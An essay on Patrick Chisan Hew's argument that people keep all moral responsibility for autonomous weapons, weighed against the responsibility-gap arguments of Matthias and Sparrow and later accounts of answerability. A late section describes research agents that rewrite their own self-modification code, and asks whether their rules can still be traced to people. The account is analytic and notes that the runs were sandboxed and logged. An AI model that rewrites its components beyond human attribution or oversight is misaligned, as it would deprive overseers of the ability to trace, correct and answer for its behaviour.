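# Patrick Chisan Hew on responsibility for autonomous weapons

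## The responsibility gap argument and Hew's place in the debate

Patrick Chisan Hew is an Australian defence scientist who has written about who bears moral responsibility for what robots, weapons and other automated systems do. He argues that people bear all of it and that machines built with foreseeable technology bear none. He published the main statement of this view in 2014, in opposition to philosophical work arguing that there may be nobody who can fairly be blamed for some acts of autonomous weapons. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. The best-known example is an attack on soldiers who are trying to surrender.

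In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an uncrewed aircraft, directed by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers. The soldiers have put down their weapons, have made it clear that they want to surrender, and threaten nobody. Sparrow stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders, and that the system attacked with full knowledge of the situation. It also had reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, that the attack would frighten the troops looking on, or that it would avenge other robots lost in battle. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. An inquiry into the machine's attack would have to decide whether to blame the people who programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, the machine itself, or no one.

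Soldiers have since surrendered to machines in a real war. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes an assault near Kharkiv in which Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade sent drones and ground robots, without infantry, against a fortified Russian position, and the defenders surrendered to an approaching uncrewed vehicle. The episode matches the setting of Sparrow's case, but not what makes the case hard, which is that the machine chooses whom to attack.

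An autonomous weapon here means one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without human action. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, a later article, similarly writes of weapons that select and attack targets "without the direct oversight of a human operator". Some weapons already met this description in 2007. Sparrow mentions the SLAM-ER, an American cruise missile that could choose a target once it reached its area of operations. He thought that such "fire and forget" weapons raised no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons. He was worried about weapons whose behaviour depends on internal states that work like beliefs, desires and values, and which revise those states as they learn. The definition therefore covers many more weapons than his argument does.

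A moral agent, in Hew's usage, is something that can deserve praise or blame for what it does. A landslide can kill people, but it is not a moral agent. Moral responsibility differs from legal responsibility, which concerns whom a court can convict or order to pay. A company may owe damages for an accident that was nobody's fault, and a person who deserves blame may have legal immunity. Hew's argument is about moral responsibility. Sparrow considers both kinds, and the writer who named the gap mostly treats them together.

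### How makers and operators lose control

Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, begins *The responsibility gap* (2004) with what it means to hold a person responsible. He says it is to expect her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or to think her a proper object of reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Either is fair only if she had control over what she did, which requires that she knew the particular facts surrounding her action and was free to choose among real alternatives. The rest of the paper argues that learning machines deprive people of this knowledge and control.

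The conditions are easy to apply to ordinary machines. The manufacturer specifies what the device will do, usually in an operating manual, and thereby hands control to the operator, who accepts responsibility for the results as long as the device behaves as specified. If it doesn't, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. In Matthias's example, someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. In other cases nobody is at fault. Suppose a NASA technician is steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody would blame the technician, and society bears the loss as it does with other accidents.

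Matthias then supposes that the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores an image of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. Again it falls into a hole. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable, that he implemented it correctly, and that the vehicle chose its route using experience it gathered only after landing. Matthias's next example, a lift in an office tower, raises the same difficulty in an everyday setting. The lift adapts to the building's traffic by trial and error, and one day it leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, badly damaging a business deal. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, but nobody can use that proof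 to predict what the lift will do on a given morning.

These examples are meant to show a general shift in how people build software. A programmer who writes every line can inspect the program, explain it and correct it, so she is responsible for its errors. A neural network stores information across numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so the builder has to infer what the system has learned by testing it. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trying actions and registering the results, goes further because the learning continues while the machine is in service. Mistakes are therefore part of how it works, and any inspection soon goes out of date. Genetic programming puts another layer of machine-written code between the designer and the product. An agent that moves around on its own may act where its maker cannot see it or step in. Matthias's examples of such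 agents include the targeting systems of military missiles, which is about as close as he comes to discussing weapons.

Matthias argues that supervision does not restore control, because these machines often know more than their operators or act too fast for them. He also does not think society can realistically give the machines up, since simpler programs cannot do the work. This leaves a growing class of actions that nobody controls enough to take the blame for, which he calls the responsibility gap. He wants law and moral practice to deal with this gap, and does not ask anyone to stop building the machines.

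The argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this act" to "nobody is responsible for it". Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote on the lift, where he says its maker might still be responsible for selling lifts of that type without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this a different matter and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. But a person can be responsible for putting an unpredictable machine to work without having foreseen what it would do, and Hew later challenges the argument on roughly this point.

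### Programmer, commander, machine

Sparrow reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He argues that to the extent that an agent is autonomous, meaning its actions originate in it and serve its own ends, nobody else can be held responsible for them. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens present his argument alongside Matthias's and apply Matthias's term "responsibility gap" to the result, and the two arguments have been discussed together since. Sparrow adds to Matthias's argument by considering the people an inquiry might actually charge.

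The programmers are obvious candidates for blame, because the weapon was presumably not supposed to bomb people who had surrendered. Sparrow agrees that they are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the risk. More importantly, an autonomous system can by its nature make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, increasingly so as it learns. Sparrow compares blaming them for such a choice to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

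That seems to leave the commanding officer, whom armed forces themselves prefer to hold responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and answers for the deaths if they do. The same might apply to an officer who uses an autonomous weapon, but Sparrow argues that autonomy is more than unpredictability. If it were not, more autonomous weapons would be less reliable, whereas their buyers expect them to hit the right target more often than a dumb bomb does. He concludes that an autonomous weapon makes a choice that the officer's orders influence but do not determine. Past some point, punishing the officer means punishing someone for a decision that he or she did not control. Sparrow admits that the sense in which the machine "could" have chosen otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious". This is a large gap in the argument, since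 the case for excusing the officer depends on it.

Sparrow judges whether a machine can be responsible by whether it can be punished. To hold something morally responsible is to treat it as a fit object of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. Docking a robot's wages, locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it would count as punishment, he argues, only if the robot suffered in a way that people found morally compelling. If we punished the robot and later learned that a different aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot and owed it compensation. No machine that existed or was being designed in 2007 came close to meeting these conditions. A machine that did would be a moral person, so sending it to die in place of a human soldier would still mean a person's death.

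Sparrow explicitly assumes that punishment requires suffering. Readers who think that blame can be fitting where punishment is impossible will not find this step decisive. Hew also concludes that the machine is not responsible, but he bases this on where its rules come from rather than on whether it can feel pain.

The argument seems contradictory because it requires a machine to be autonomous enough to excuse its commander but not autonomous enough to take the blame. Sparrow answers with the example of child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real decisions, which the adults giving the orders do not fully control, but the child does not understand the moral weight of those decisions well enough to deserve punishment for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to enter this middle region and stay there for the foreseeable future. The comparison shows that such a region exists, but it gives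 weaker support for excusing the adults, since many people would say that whoever arms a child is to blame for what the child then does.

### From the gap to a case against the weapons

Matthias thought that society would have to live with the machines, but Sparrow concludes that armies should not use them. His premise is that *jus in bello*, the part of just war theory that governs conduct in the fighting, requires that someone can be responsible for each death. Killing enemies without meeting that condition treats them "like vermin" and denies their relatives an answer about who killed them and why. The rule that fighters must tell soldiers from civilians also presupposes somebody who can break it, and without a culprit, no prosecution can deter the next crime. Sparrow allows for accidents, but he objects to a means of fighting that *typically* leaves no one responsible, and he thinks this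 is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

An army could decree that the officer will answer for whatever the weapon does. Sparrow considers this the only available solution and rejects it as unfair to the officer. Using these weapons therefore wrongs either the people they may kill, if no one answers for their deaths, or the officer, if he or she must answer for a decision the machine made.

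He also does not expect a human veto to last. Requiring an operator to approve every attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. But combat is speeding up, radio links are an obvious target for jamming, and a force that needs human approval will be at a disadvantage against one that does not. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a display in which software has already marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the software is wrong, it is unclear how much of the decision was the pilot's. Hew took up a closely related problem nine years later.

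Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, makes the legal version of the case. A robot cannot form criminal intent, and international courts try only natural persons. Commanders are responsible for crimes by subordinates that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish, but this doctrine does not cover a robot's actions because a robot cannot commit a crime. Civil claims would fare little better, at least in the United States, where victims cannot sue the military over wartime combat and contractors who build to government specifications are largely immune. Human Rights Watch wants an international ban. It defines the weapons as ones that operate without meaningful human control, so its legal analysis assumes from the start that such control is missing.

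### Hew's work and its reception

Hew was working for Australia's Department of Defence when he took up these questions. The Australian Army Research Centre's profile *Patrick Hew* describes him as a senior research scientist with the department's Defence Science and Technology Group. His doctorate covered mathematics and intelligent information processing systems. Since joining the department in 2000, he has worked on border protection at sea, amphibious task groups, air and missile defence, electronic warfare and submarine operations.

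Five of Hew's texts bear on responsibility for autonomous weapons. The earliest, *The Generation of Situational Awareness within Autonomous Systems* (2006), is a technical report for the department on how much awareness of its surroundings a system needs to act autonomously in a given situation. In *The Blind Spot in Robot-Enabled Warfare* (2010), an article for the Australian Army's journal, Hew argues that roadside bombs are robots and that Western armies have failed to notice that their enemies are already fighting with robots.

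Hew makes his main philosophical argument in *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* (2014), where he names both Matthias and Sparrow among his opponents. He restates the conclusion for soldiers in *Robot-enabled warfare*, an undated forum post for the Australian Army Research Centre. The post refers to "an article I wrote in 2014", so it dates from that year or later. *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency* (2016) discusses the American cruiser *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people aboard. Hew asks whether a badly designed command system can leave the commander unable to bear responsibility.

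Hew writes on ethics in a personal capacity. In his 2014 and 2016 papers, he states that the opinions are his alone and do not necessarily represent those of the Department of Defence, and the forum post has a similar notice. His conclusions show what one experienced defence analyst thinks and are not statements of Australian policy.

Sparrow's side of the dispute frames the debate among writers on weapons. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, calls arguments like Sparrow's a staple of the literature and lists Human Rights Watch among those who make them, though he thinks they fail. Hew's 2014 paper has been taken up most clearly in machine ethics, which tries to design artificial agents that can make morally right decisions. Writers in that field cite it only for the point that AI systems do not determine their own rules, which they list alongside the lack of intentions or sentience as a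 reason to deny such systems full moral agency. They leave out the half of the paper that matters most for weapons, which concerns the people who remain responsible. The influence of the 2016 paper is harder to gauge in either field.

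## Hew's argument that people keep all the responsibility

Hew opens *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* with the example of a mousetrap. Because the trap senses pressure on its trigger and snaps shut without human intervention, engineers would class it as an intelligent agent by the undemanding textbook definition, but nobody would blame it for killing a mouse. Hew says the trap acts entirely at the volition of the people who designed, built, placed and armed it, so they hold all the responsibility for it and the trap holds none. If a mousetrap could deserve praise or blame, so could any automatic device.

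He then restates this in terms of rules. The trap follows a rule, roughly "if the pressure passes a threshold, release", and people supplied that rule. A weapon that learns is much more complicated, but Hew argues it is in the same position as long as people supplied its rules or whatever gave it those rules.

### The criterion and the procedure

If *S* is the system in question, Hew writes *S′* for the systems that supplied its rules, *S″* for the systems that supplied those systems with theirs, and so on. Picking one supplier at each step gives a chain, and most systems have many chains because they have many suppliers. Under Hew's criterion, *S* is not a moral agent if, for every chain, there is a finite number *n* such that *S⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾* is a human, or several humans, outside all the systems from *S* to *S⁽ⁿ⁾*. For a handmade mousetrap, *n* is 0 because its makers are *S′*. If a machine assembled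 the trap, the chain through that machine is one step longer.

The humans have to be outside the system because people can also be parts of one. Someone lying in ambush for a mouse may well deserve blame, and Hew does not want to excuse her just because a human is involved. He uses the criterion only to rule systems out as moral agents. A system that is not ruled out might still lack something else that moral agency requires, and he does not try to say what would be enough.

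The argument so far does not settle who is responsible. Hew adds a separate procedure for this, which assigns responsibility for *S* to the humans at the ends of the chains once the criterion has ruled *S* out. He presents the procedure as implied by the criterion, but it is a further claim, and most of the dispute is about it. Sparrow agrees that nobody could blame a foreseeable machine, but denies that the blame must then fall on a person.

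The argument also needs a premise about technology, that every chain ends in people. In 2014 Hew examined the likely exceptions and found that each had a layer that stayed as a programmer had left it. Self-modifying code changes as it runs, but the section that makes the changes stays the same. A machine learning system uses an unchanging learning program to revise how it turns inputs into outputs. Evolutionary computing breeds and culls candidate solutions using mechanisms that a programmer specified. Even "meta-adaptive" systems, which adjust the way they adapt, make those adjustments under a fixed logic. Hew's general point is that any such machine consists of a part that changes and a fixed part that changes it, and that the fixed part can be traced back to people.

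### A weapon that learned its targets

Suppose an army buys a small aircraft that circles over an area, looks for armoured vehicles and dives on any it finds. Nobody wrote down what an armoured vehicle looks like. The makers trained a classifier on labelled images, and one day it takes a tractor with a metal trailer for a troop carrier. Applied to this invented case, Hew's method gives chains like these:

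| Rule the weapon follows | Immediate supplier | People at the end of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Search this valley for the next two hours | The officer who launches it | The same officer |
| Attack only if the classifier is at least 90% confident | The officials who approved the weapon | The same officials |
| Dive on whatever passes that test | The flight software team | The same team |
| Shapes like this one are armour | A learning program run on labelled images | The engineers who chose the program, and the people who chose and labelled the images |

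The weapon's code contained no instruction to attack tractors, and perhaps nobody in the right-hand column could have predicted that it would. In Hew's view, this affects how large each person's share of responsibility is, but the weapon's share is still zero. He calls the size of each person's share a separate and non-trivial question.

The example also shows that Hew has to understand "supplying rules" broadly. The officer wrote no software, but she counts as supplying them because the place and time she set for the search are among the rules the weapon follows, just as the person who arms a mousetrap counts along with its designer.

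### The replies to Matthias and Sparrow

One of the three reasons Hew finds in Matthias's argument is that learning machines are unpredictable but do work that simpler machines cannot. Hew accepts this and gives part of the responsibility to the people who choose to build or use such a machine. Matthias had tried to rule this out in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its makers tuned it to avoid missing cancers, so it sometimes diagnoses cancer in healthy people, and Matthias says that "society as a whole" has decided to run that risk. Hew replies that individuals make such choices. A person who decides to go along with everyone else is still making a choice, and if someone coerced her, the coercer is responsible.

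Matthias points to "layers of obscurity" between maker and machine. Hew calls this point immensely important for dividing responsibility among the many people who contribute to a modern system, but sees no reason in it to give the machine a share. Hew also agrees that the machine's rules change while it is in use, but replies that the rules by which it *learns* do not. He therefore treats the changing rules as another form of unpredictability, an objection he has already answered.

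Hew is not entirely fair to Matthias. He summarises the responsibility gap accurately enough, saying that blaming people would be unjust and blaming the machine would upset the traditional ways of assigning blame. But he then twice rejects "the conclusion" that responsibility belongs to the machine, which Matthias never drew. Matthias did write that certain erroneous *behaviour* "must be attributed to the machine itself", which is easy to misread. He defines the gap, though, as nobody having enough control to take responsibility, and he says in another footnote that it "concerns the human part of the human–machine relationship". Proving that the machine is not to blame therefore does not close the gap. Hew engages Matthias's argument only when he claims that a person can answer for choosing to use an unpredictable machine, and that claim does not rely on the chains.

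Hew's disagreement with Sparrow is partly about words. To an engineer, a machine is autonomous if it gets from sensors to action on its own. To many philosophers, especially followers of Kant, an agent is autonomous if it can impose the moral law on itself. A weapon could be highly autonomous in the engineer's sense without being autonomous in the philosopher's sense at all. Hew thinks Sparrow's worry depends on leaving the meaning of autonomy open and on forecasts by enthusiasts for artificial minds. Sparrow agrees with Hew about simple machines. He writes that if anyone is responsible for what results from a thing with little or no autonomy, it is the person who put it there. They disagree about whether weapons that learn will soon have more autonomy than that.

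If machines will not be responsible for what they do, Hew says, Sparrow's question of whether the programmer, the officer or the machine is responsible loses its third option. This leaves a scale from a faulty machine used correctly, for which the programmer is responsible, to a working machine used incorrectly, for which the officer is. Sparrow's example of a weapon that bombs surrendering troops does not fit easily on this scale, because he rules out both a targeting error and confused orders. Hew's best answer is probably that the weapon is either defective by the standard of what the army wanted, or doing what its makers warned it might do, in which case the officer should not have sent it there. He can dismiss the weapon's "own reasons" because people supplied the rules that produced them.

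A weapon may perform exactly as well as its tests predicted, in a setting for which officials approved it, and still kill the wrong people, because the tests predicted some errors. Such a weapon is neither faulty nor misused. Hew's procedure still assigns responsibility for the deaths to the people at the ends of the chains, but his scale doesn't explain what any of them did wrong.

### Whether responsibility dwindles

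A reviewer asked Hew whether responsibility dwindles over longer chains. If a person builds a machine that builds a more sophisticated machine, and so on for a huge number of generations, is that person still responsible for what the last machine does?

Hew first considers a mousetrap produced by a long line of simple assembly machines. People hold all the responsibility for a mousetrap, and the trap is the same however many machines come before it. If people's responsibility ended after some number of generations of machines, they could escape it by adding pointless machines to the production line. Hew concludes that no such number exists.

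The mousetrap is a known product, however, and the reviewer's worry is stronger when nobody could foresee what the last machine would be. So Hew imagines someone switching on a single machine without knowing what it will build. She seems responsible for the result. If she then learned that the machine contained a thousand hidden generations of builders, and responsibility shrank with each generation, the discovery would relieve her of some of it, although her choice and the outcome are the same as before. Hew admits that this is unsatisfactory rather than contradictory, which seems right. He has a good case that the number of generations makes no difference. But someone who thinks that responsibility shrinks with *unpredictability* can accept both of his examples, because a mousetrap is predictable and the sealed machine is equally unpredictable whatever it contains.

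Finally, Hew considers machines that become more sophisticated by rewriting the machines that made them, until the rules bear no resemblance to what people supplied. He concedes that such a system escapes the criterion and that responsibility "has been redirected into an infinite loop". He means that some system in the chain helped supply the rules of the systems that supplied its own, so tracing the chain back never reaches a person.

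### Whose rules are learned rules?

Hew says that if training applied by humans determines the weights of a neural network, like the one behind the weapon in the example, then external humans supplied its rules. This is reasonable for the tractor, because particular people chose the images. It is less obvious for a machine that goes on learning in service, such as Matthias's Mars vehicle, which learned from the ground it crossed. If the ground counts as a supplier of rules, then not all of the vehicle's rules trace back to people, and Hew's criterion no longer excludes it. Hew can hardly accept that, since the criterion would also fail to exclude a thermostat that adjusts itself to a draughty house. He has to say that the world provides only inputs, while the learning program supplies the rules. A mouse's weight is only an input to a mousetrap, but it leaves the trap's rule unchanged, whereas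 training data largely determine a learned rule.

Counting data as a source of rules causes a different problem when people provide the data. The procedure then identifies everyone who did so, including a photographer whose picture of a tank ended up in the training set. Hew would presumably give her zero share of the responsibility, but that is a judgement about fault, which the chains contain no information about.

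Hew traces his idea to Aristotle, for whom an act is compulsory if its "moving principle" lies outside the person, who contributes nothing. One of Aristotle's examples is a man carried off by the wind, but Hew requires the outside source to be human. So whenever his criterion rules a machine out, following the procedure leads to people at the end of every chain. His guarantee that people remain responsible therefore comes partly from how he wrote the criterion.

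The restriction matters again for human beings. Parents and teachers supply many of a person's rules, so the criterion could excuse everybody. Hew proposes that an adult "in her right mind" is among the suppliers of her own rules. One chain is then *S*, *S*, *S* and so on without end, and the criterion does not rule her out. In support, he says only that such an adult would typically count as a moral agent and that the criterion should give the same result.

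Hew could argue that an adult can change both her habits and the way she forms them, for instance by learning to distrust her first impressions, whereas a learning program of 2014 could not change how it learned. That difference is real, but her brain also has basic learning mechanisms that she did not choose and cannot rewrite. If fixed mechanisms disqualify the machine, it is unclear why they do not disqualify her. The only answer in his criterion as written is that no human designed hers. Two minds that worked identically could then differ in whether anyone may blame them, merely because one evolved and the other was made in a factory. This is hard to reconcile with Hew's own advice that conditions for moral agency should not depend on what the agent is made of.

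Other writers look for the difference in how the agent relates to its rules. Podschwadek (2017), in *On the fallibility of artificial moral agents*, argues that a praiseworthy agent must endorse moral rules because it values them, not from fear or because someone built them in. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, requires a moral agent to have intentions, responsiveness to moral reasons and autonomy, and finds that artificial agents normally fall short. A weapon like the one that hit the tractor fails these tests too, so Hew's view that it deserves no blame is better supported than the criterion he uses to reach it.

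### Machines that rewrite themselves

Hew asked ethicists to watch for one warning sign, a system that rewrites its components until nobody can attribute them to a human. Several AI systems from 2025 and 2026 rewrite themselves, so they are a good test of whether this sign has appeared.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that edits its own code to become better at programming. It starts as one simple agent, made of ordinary code around an existing language model. At each step, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent uses records of its own performance to propose an improvement, which it writes into a copy of itself. The copy joins the archive if it can still edit code. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, rose from 20% to 50%. People still fixed much of the system in advance, including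 the language model, the benchmark, the archive's rules, the method of choosing which agent to copy, and the step that directs each agent's search for improvements. Hew's 2014 description of self-modifying code fits this system well.

Hew's argument fits the successor system less well. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let the system also edit the part of itself that does the modifying. They gave it a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code, and without further prompting it built itself a memory and a way of tracking which changes had helped. To test whether it had become better at improving things, the researchers took modifying parts that had evolved on other tasks, froze them, and had them produce graders for Olympiad-level mathematics. The score rose by 0.62 in the median run, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the original, human-written modifying part typically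 achieved no gain. So the machine had rewritten the mechanism that supplies its rules, and the rewritten mechanism worked much better. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) groups this system with Gödel Agent, which also edits its own modification procedure. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Gödel Agent does this by patching its code.

Whether the chain now loops depends on how one counts systems. If each version is a separate system, version 60 got its rules from an earlier version, and the chain soon leads back to the agent that people wrote. But on this way of counting, the chain for anything people build would always lead back to people, and the loop that Hew describes would be impossible. If the program is instead one system that persists through its changes, it supplies some of its own rules, as Hew says an adult human does. There is then a chain that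 never reaches a person. The criterion, read literally, requires only one such chain, so an experimental program that grades mathematics proofs would have passed a test that Hew thought out of reach.

Hew could reply that the language model does the actual rewriting and that people trained it. That is true, but it only adds a chain that ends in people, and the chain that loops is still there. His warning sign supports him better, because it concerns whether anyone can still attribute the components to people, and here they can. Zhang and colleagues logged every prompt and code change, and they fixed the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the number of rounds. In their main experiments they also fixed the method of choosing parents, but in a side experiment they let the system rewrite it. The system's version did better than random choice and worse than the method people had designed,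 though the differences were not statistically significant. They observe that every working system has "some fixed boundary", such as its hardware or its objective, and they leave pushing that boundary outward to future work. All the experiments ran in sealed test environments and did not involve weapons.

Models that write much of the code for their successors form a different pattern. Each model is a new system, so the chain runs back through a finite number of models to one whose code people wrote. This is the dwindling case again, without a loop. There are also shorter chains to people, as long as people choose each new model's training data and objective, set the tests it must pass and decide to release it. If models took over those choices too, only the long chain to the earliest programmers would remain, and the procedure would hold those programmers responsible for a machine they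 had never heard of. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper leaves something of this kind to future work, in which an agent would rewrite its own training script and update the underlying model.

If a system's chain did loop, Hew's procedure would name nobody, because it applies only to systems that the criterion has ruled out. Escaping the criterion would not be enough to make the machine a moral agent either, so there would be a responsibility gap on Hew's own terms. He could still use his first reply to Matthias and hold responsible whoever chose to build the system or switch it on. That reply works equally well whether a machine's chain ends or loops, provided someone made a choice bad enough to be blamed for.

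## Whether a responsible person can always be found

Hew and Sparrow agree that no foreseeable weapon can deserve blame for what it does. Hew's proof of this does not weaken Sparrow's reasons for excusing the programmer and the officer.

In *Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies*, Hew treats responsibility as something divided into portions. He holds that the machine's portion is zero, so people hold all of it. This follows only if there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide, an assumption that Hew's wording makes easy to miss. Sparrow claims that for some deaths the total may be zero.

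Hew must therefore also assume that choosing to build or use an unpredictable machine is enough to make a person responsible for what it does. He relies on this assumption in his reply to Matthias and in the example of the sealed machine. In that example, he says it "would seem reasonable" that whoever switches the machine on gains total responsibility for the result, and adds only that his own procedure has the same implication.

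Sparrow accepts something close to this premise for artillery, where the officer is responsible for stray shells, but not for weapons that really choose their targets. Hew's criterion is some help here, because if people supplied all of a weapon's rules, its "choices" may be no more than unpredictability, and Sparrow's own view of artillery should then apply to it. The dispute about the officer's responsibility is largely about whether a learning weapon is more like a shell or a child soldier.

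### A commander who took every precaution

Even if the weapon is like a shell, one case is hard. Suppose that a farmer was driving the tractor that the invented aircraft mistook for a troop carrier. The officer who launched the aircraft had read test results showing that such mistakes were rare. She had confirmed that civilians had left the valley, had limited the search to two hours, and had no safer way to stop an armoured column that was about to attack a town. The farmer had come back without telling anyone. The officer knew that something like this could happen and took the risk, and most people would probably say she was right to.

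Since Hew defines responsibility as deserving praise or blame, his premise implies that the officer deserves blame for the farmer's death, though it is hard to see what she did wrong. The same is true of the engineers and officials if they were equally careful. Hew must either accept blame without fault, which is the unfairness Sparrow complained of, or use a weaker kind of responsibility than his definition allows. Two later writers have developed such a kind.

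### Answering for a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, looks for something that the commander does control. On his definition, a person controls an outcome if she can give an order such that the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations if she gave it, and in none of them if she did not. A commander who tells a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs one particular truck, because in a similar situation it might have bombed a different truck or nothing. She does control a broader outcome, in which the weapon is on patrol and may or may not bomb something.

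Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who operates a machine that picks one of two victims at random. The killer does not control which of them dies, but he is plainly responsible. Unlike the commander, the killer means harm, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers on a dangerous attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and one of the rangers die. The leader may have done nothing blameworthy, but Himmelreich considers him answerable, meaning that others can still call on him to explain why he took the risk, and that he may owe an apology.

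The broader outcome, "some target is bombed or no target is bombed", is true whatever anyone does, so the definition works only because Himmelreich counts the weapon's deployment as part of the outcome. The commander therefore controls only whether to send the weapon and accept the risks. This is still useful to Hew, because it gives a reason for the premise that he had only found plausible. The officer in the valley is answerable for a risk she chose to take, even if she is not to blame.

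Himmelreich extends the argument to a weapon that deliberately attacks people it knows to be illegitimate targets, since the commander accepts this risk too. This is less convincing, because an officer can learn from tests how often a weapon mistakes tractors for tanks, but may learn very little from them about how likely it is to take revenge on prisoners. Himmelreich also leaves open when a commander is blameworthy as well as answerable, and how unlikely a harm can be and still count as part of the risk she took.

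Sparrow would probably still object, because he wants someone to be responsible for each death, and Himmelreich holds the commander responsible for the risk but not for "the bombing as such". The commander can tell the farmer's family why she sent a weapon to the valley, but her only explanation for the attack on their tractor is that the weapon made a mistake.

### Many answerable people

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and makes people answerable for the harm itself. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm, even if she was not at fault, when she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. His main example, taken from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him, he would wrong them again. Kiener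 argues that the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he was taking care. Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not count this as genuine moral responsibility, and he offers his account as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof.

With AI there are usually many people in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they do, and Kiener holds both people answerable for the whole crash. He argues that two people can each be fully responsible without either being solely responsible, and he rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with less left for the others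 each time a person is added.

Kiener's account improves on Hew's in two ways. Kiener does not need to assume a fixed total of responsibility, so he avoids inferring that people have all of it because the machine has none. His obligation condition can also exclude people whom Hew's chains include for no good reason. For example, the photographer whose picture of a tank ended up in the training data contributed to the tractor's destruction, but she had no duty to guard against a weapon's mistakes.

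Kiener argues that this abundance creates a dilemma, because making everyone answer is impractical and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens had earlier made a similar proposal for weapons, in which a person of high standing signs a "blank cheque" for responsibility in return for social prestige. Kiener also doubts that blame would still be necessary once there was a fair practice of answering, unless the answers revealed a fault. That is easier to accept for a car crash than for the killing of surrendering soldiers, whose families may want a conviction.

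### Who bears how much

Hew left the division of responsibility open in 2014 and returned to it briefly in 2016. There he says that for certain systems, people should be able to state at any time who is responsible and in what proportions. He suggests that a method for deciding this might consider which parts of the system each person can inspect or change, and how often each can intervene. An engineer can alter the classifier, but perhaps only once a year, while an operator cannot alter it but can call off an attack at any moment. Hew does not say how to weigh these two factors against each other.

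Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, had already argued that the military chain of command provides the answer. Miller (2025) builds a fuller account on the idea of joint action, in which each person does his or her part toward an end that all share and none could reach alone. Suppose a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Analysts confirm it from drone video, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for his or her own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death.

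Miller applies this to weapons that learn. Leaders who deployed a weapon they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are responsible if it does unjust harm. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. This account fits the crew of a drone better than it fits an engineer who finished work on a classifier five years earlier and never heard of the mission. She and the officer probably do not share an end in Miller's sense.

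He also argues that armies can close responsibility gaps by redesigning people's roles. Someone who takes on a role acquires new moral duties, so an army can decide in advance who will answer for a weapon. Sparrow thought it unfair to make an officer answer for a machine's decisions. It seems less unfair if the officer knew the terms when accepting the role and has the authority to refuse to use the weapon.

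### Four kinds of gap

These writers partly mean different things by "responsibility". Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish four kinds of responsibility that AI can undermine. The table shows how Hew's view relates to each.

| Gap | What is missing | What Hew's view provides |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | A culprit if somebody chose badly, but nobody if everyone was careful |
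| Moral accountability | People who can explain their decisions to each other | People to question, who may not understand the weapon well enough to explain what happened |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain themselves to a public body that can judge them | Nothing directly, since this depends on institutions |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | A reason to take the duty seriously, but not the means to fulfil it |

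Hew's argument helps most with active responsibility, because designers and officers who cannot blame a machine have more reason to be careful. But that reason may not be enough to make them act responsibly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of soldiers who know they must use an AI weapon lawfully but still use it illegally because their training was poor or their superiors pressured them.

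They accept that some culpability gaps are tolerable. A bridge can collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society does not insist on finding a culprit. But they say it is still unsettled what reasonable care would be with AI. The officer in the valley did everything that seemed reasonable, but it is not clear who sets that standard for a weapon whose mistakes nobody can fully anticipate.

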